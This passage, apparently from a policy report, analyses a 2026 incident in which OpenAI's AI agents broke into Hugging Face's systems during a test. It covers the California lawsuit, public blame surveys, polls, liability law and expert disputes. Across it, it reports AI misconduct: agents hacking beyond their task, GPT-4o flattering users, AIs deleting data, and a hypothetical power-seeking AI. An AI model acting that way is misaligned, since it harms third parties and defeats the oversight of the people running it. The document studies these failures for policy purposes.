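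The records needed for such a test are in dispute. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations.

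The lawsuit could also make OpenAI pay for harm to another company. California says the attack occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks. The state is seeking financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If such cases succeed, developers will have more reason to delay a risky test before anyone is hurt.

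### What carries over to more capable AI

The companies that made these decisions are also building the next generation of models, so their habits are likely to matter again. In both April 2025 and July 2026, somebody at OpenAI had noticed something odd, but the people in charge either gave it too little weight or never heard about it. The company's conduct in September 2026 was better, but it is too early to know whether the improvement will last once public attention moves on.

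OpenAI's past and present staff disagree about whether its trial-and-error approach has worked. Brundage now regrets helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", or learning from a series of releases. He accepts that companies need experience, but says that releasing a product with known flaws lets a company ship sooner without learning any faster. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the approach had been a great success, and that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this because of it. The GPT-4o episode supports both views. OpenAI learned from the release how many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice, but it already knew that flattery was a risk and could have tested for it.

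Both corrections needed several attempts, which is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions before it replaced the model, and its first repair after the agents' break-in failed within about a day. Suppose a company's systems have 50 weaknesses and each round of repairs removes 80% of those left. On average, 10 remain after the first round, 2 after the second and 0.4 after the third. A company that can complete three rounds is fairly safe, but one whose first failure is irreversible has to rely on a system with 10 weaknesses.

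More careful testing can provide some of those rounds before anything goes wrong, as OpenAI's attempts to break into its own systems did in September. But this works best for security flaws, which engineers know how to recognise and patch. Robinson says alignment is a science problem rather than an engineering one, because "we don't know how" to do it. If he is right, each further round may reduce the danger much less than it would for security flaws, and training that removes one unwanted behaviour may introduce another.

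## Surveys and policy records on who gets the blame

After an AI failure, people may blame the company that ran the system, the model itself or the user. Blaming the company could lower concern about advanced AI, because a careless company sounds like a problem regulators already know how to handle. It could also raise concern, if people expect equally careless companies to build much more capable models. Or concern could stay the same while people change their minds about whom to punish. No study seems to have tested which of these happens, though several come close to testing it.

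### Whether one worry displaces another

Critics have long said that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

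The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The last experiment had 4,800 participants and repeated questions from the first two.

| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Last experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
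| How serious immediate harms would be | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely immediate harms are | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, only the two effects in the top row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger experiment.

This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of harm, but it measures how reading about catastrophe affects concern about present harms, while the question here is how blaming a deployer affects concern about catastrophe. Respondents also didn't have to trade one risk off against the other. They could rate both 9 out of 10, whereas a legislature has limited time and a research funder has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves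 open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argues more broadly that people should generally presume that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are false. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer some support from tests of campaign messages. They say that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, raise public concern about AI, and that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. If so, news of deployment failures might add to concern about AI rather than use it up. But several of these researchers work for campaigning organisations, and people who worry about losing their jobs to AI may not also worry about humans losing control of it.

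### How people divide blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 participants each read one of three versions of the story and rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

| What participants read | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
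|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek power and hacks accounts to get money for this | 49 | 73 |

The last two rows are almost the same, although an AI that seeks power would alarm an alignment researcher far more than one that picks a bad way to do its task. So how much people blame an AI is a poor guide to how much they fear more advanced AI.

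Another experiment added a developer that had either skipped its safety tests or ignored the results. Participants thought the developer had done a lot to cause the harm. Adding the developer made them rate the user as less responsible, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. This result is the best evidence that people can blame a company without excusing its model. Participants also blamed the user less when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans. In the version where the AI chose hacking, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28.

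A court may have to make the shares of blame add up to 100%, and it can't give any to an AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. The cases included an AI that deleted a business's data. In at least one of their cases, 36% of participants put some of the fault on the AI itself. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had started with the same division responded quite differently:

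| | Victim | Company running the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second scaled up the other shares in proportion. The third blamed the company less than before and the victim much more. In 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. If proportional scaling doesn't count, the figure is 27%. The higher figure matters if a company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer generally does for an employee at work. The researchers don't commit to that view.

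Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, called a related pattern the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person close to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure despite having little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. For example, an engineer whose coding agent deletes a database might take the blame for permissions that someone else set.

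This was harder with the July intrusion, because OpenAI had built the models, set their task and run the test. In August 2026 YouGov asked Britons who was most accountable for incidents of this kind. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers and 7% chose the company whose systems the AI had breached. People over 65 were somewhat more likely to blame the researchers or engineers (21%). The published answers didn't include the AI itself, so the poll can't show how many people would have blamed the model.

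### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues think the word "rogue" excuses managers. They argue that investigators who start by asking why a model behaved as it did risk giving the company a defence, because a company would rather explain an unprecedented machine than a missed alert. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning failed safeguards. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, made a similar complaint in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* He said the companies seemed to be blaming the model when they could have admitted to botching an experiment.

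The opposite worry is that blaming a failure on misconfiguration excuses the model. If a company closes one gap but keeps using a model that looks for gaps, the hazard grows as the model becomes more capable. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, gives the example of an AI that was supposed to prevent sorting errors in a list and deleted the list. It argues that the same problem has more serious consequences in more capable systems. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* accepts that attributing intent to a model can absolve the people who built it, but points out that a company can be responsible for a model it does not fully control.

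Both worries assume that the choice of words affects what people think. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain wording. For example, the human-like text described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that make predictions, while the plain text described companies using algorithms to make them.

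The recommendation texts come closest to testing the question here, because the plain version often named the company where the human-like version named the machine. For these texts, the wording made no meaningful difference to how much responsibility readers assigned to the developer or the AI, or to how much they worried about humans losing control. For language models, the wording did not affect how much responsibility readers assigned to the developer, but the results on the AI's responsibility and on loss of control were inconclusive.

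This should reassure both sides only a little. A further group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, but blamed users and developers about as much as before. Even these articles did not clearly change their worry about losing control, so the questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect an effect of wording. The other texts were also neutral explanations of the technology and did not describe a harm that someone was to blame for.

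Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same account of the July intrusion, but with an ending that attributes it either to OpenAI's missing monitors or to the model's persistence. They could then ask participants about today's AI and about far more capable AI. They could also have participants divide a fixed budget between enforcing security rules and alignment research, which would force a trade-off that rating scales don't require. With about 400 people per group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

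Until somebody runs such a test, the facts of an incident seem to affect blame more than the adjectives used to describe it. When Carro and Lagnado changed who had chosen the harmful method, blame for the user fell by more than a third. But the facts may not sway everyone. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Anyone who firmly believes this will treat every failure as a human one, whatever the evidence about the model.

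### Polls before and after July 2026

American opinion of AI was worsening before the intrusion. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that after the intrusion, Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The three-point rise could easily be chance if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277.

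An October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* found that a much higher share, 57%, called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap probably reflects the questions more than a change in opinion, because half of the respondents in September were unsure or gave no answer, compared with almost none in October. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The loss of decision-making ability is close to what the theory of gradual disempowerment describes. Without an earlier poll that asked the same questions, we cannot tell whether the July intrusion raised any of these figures.

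Politics also complicates the link between incidents and concern. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in the United States were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, although both groups had lived through the same incidents. Americans had also heard other alarming news by then, including an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and calls from AI companies for a slowdown, which 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed.

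The September poll gives some evidence against the idea that blaming companies makes people complacent about AI. In that poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, so at least 28% held both views. The overlap may be much larger, but the published totals don't show its size or whether either view led to the other.

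### How laws and inquiries divide responsibility

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the provider has to manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell the provider about serious risks. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This division works well when a hospital ignores the instructions for a diagnostic tool. It is harder to apply when an agent does harm only because a persistent model was combined with loose permissions, since both parties may have met the usual standards.

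According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, a 2026 Colorado law covers discrimination cases over important decisions that automated systems helped to make, and allocates fault between developers and deployers by degree. Experiments often can't supply percentages for each party's contribution to a harm, but fault also depends on how careless each party was, which a court can judge even when the harm wouldn't have happened without both.

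California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report certain safety incidents to the state. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the July intrusion probably fell below the reporting thresholds of this law and similar ones in Illinois and New York. Even when an incident qualifies, these laws require little more than a summary. Policymakers therefore depended on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish.

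Several official inquiries may produce more information. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues list investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. The announcements they link to describe the incident differently. The title of the Senate announcement refers to hacking and the "existential risk" of AI products, while Alabama and Montana call the incident a data breach. Although a title doesn't fix the scope of an investigation, an inquiry into a data breach would naturally concentrate on passwords, alerts and how quickly the company told its victim, and could finish without examining how OpenAI had trained the model.

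### A warning shot or ordinary negligence

Experts disagreed about the intrusion within a day of OpenAI's announcement. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called it clear evidence that society does not know how to build more powerful agents safely (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Jake Williams, a security researcher, strongly suspected a "control failure" in OpenAI's testing laboratory and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again.

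The two readings support different remedies, though they overlap more than the argument suggests.

| Remedy | If the intrusion was a warning shot | If it was ordinary negligence |
|---|---|---|
| More research on alignment | Needed, because nobody can reliably align capable models | Little reason for it |
| Penalties and compensation | Useful, but would not solve the technical problem | The main remedy |
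| Security controls outside the model | Needed while alignment remains unsolved | Needed, as for any risky software |
| Compulsory incident reports | Needed to discover how models fail | Needed to discover what managers knew |
| Government testing of models | Needed, including for unreleased models | Useful mainly for checking safeguards |

CNAS favours the first reading. It wants companies to be able to work together on alignment without fear of competition law, and it wants more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main body for testing AI. The centre receives about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. Like CNAS, Covino and colleagues want a voluntary federal scheme for checking models before release to cover models that companies use only internally. They would also give defenders better access to capable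 AI, because Hugging Face said the safeguards on commercial models had hampered its response.

Evidence for a warning shot can also strengthen a case for negligence. To win in an American court, a victim generally has to show that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused foreseeable harm. Alignment researchers had predicted for years that models would pursue their tasks in ways nobody wanted. Covino and colleagues also cite media reports that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to such incidents. If those reports are right, the company will find it harder to call the intrusion unforeseeable. After July, other developers will find it even harder to say that about a similar incident.

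The readings conflict more seriously over models that can defeat every known precaution. A developer might take reasonable care with such a model and still do great harm, and a victim who had to prove carelessness would get nothing. Strict liability removes that requirement. The EU applies it to AI products released from 9 December 2026, but no American state has such a rule specifically for AI products, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues. Strict liability would give developers a reason to hold back a model they could not contain, even if they had followed every accepted practice. That incentive weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay, and compensation is no use if nobody survives.
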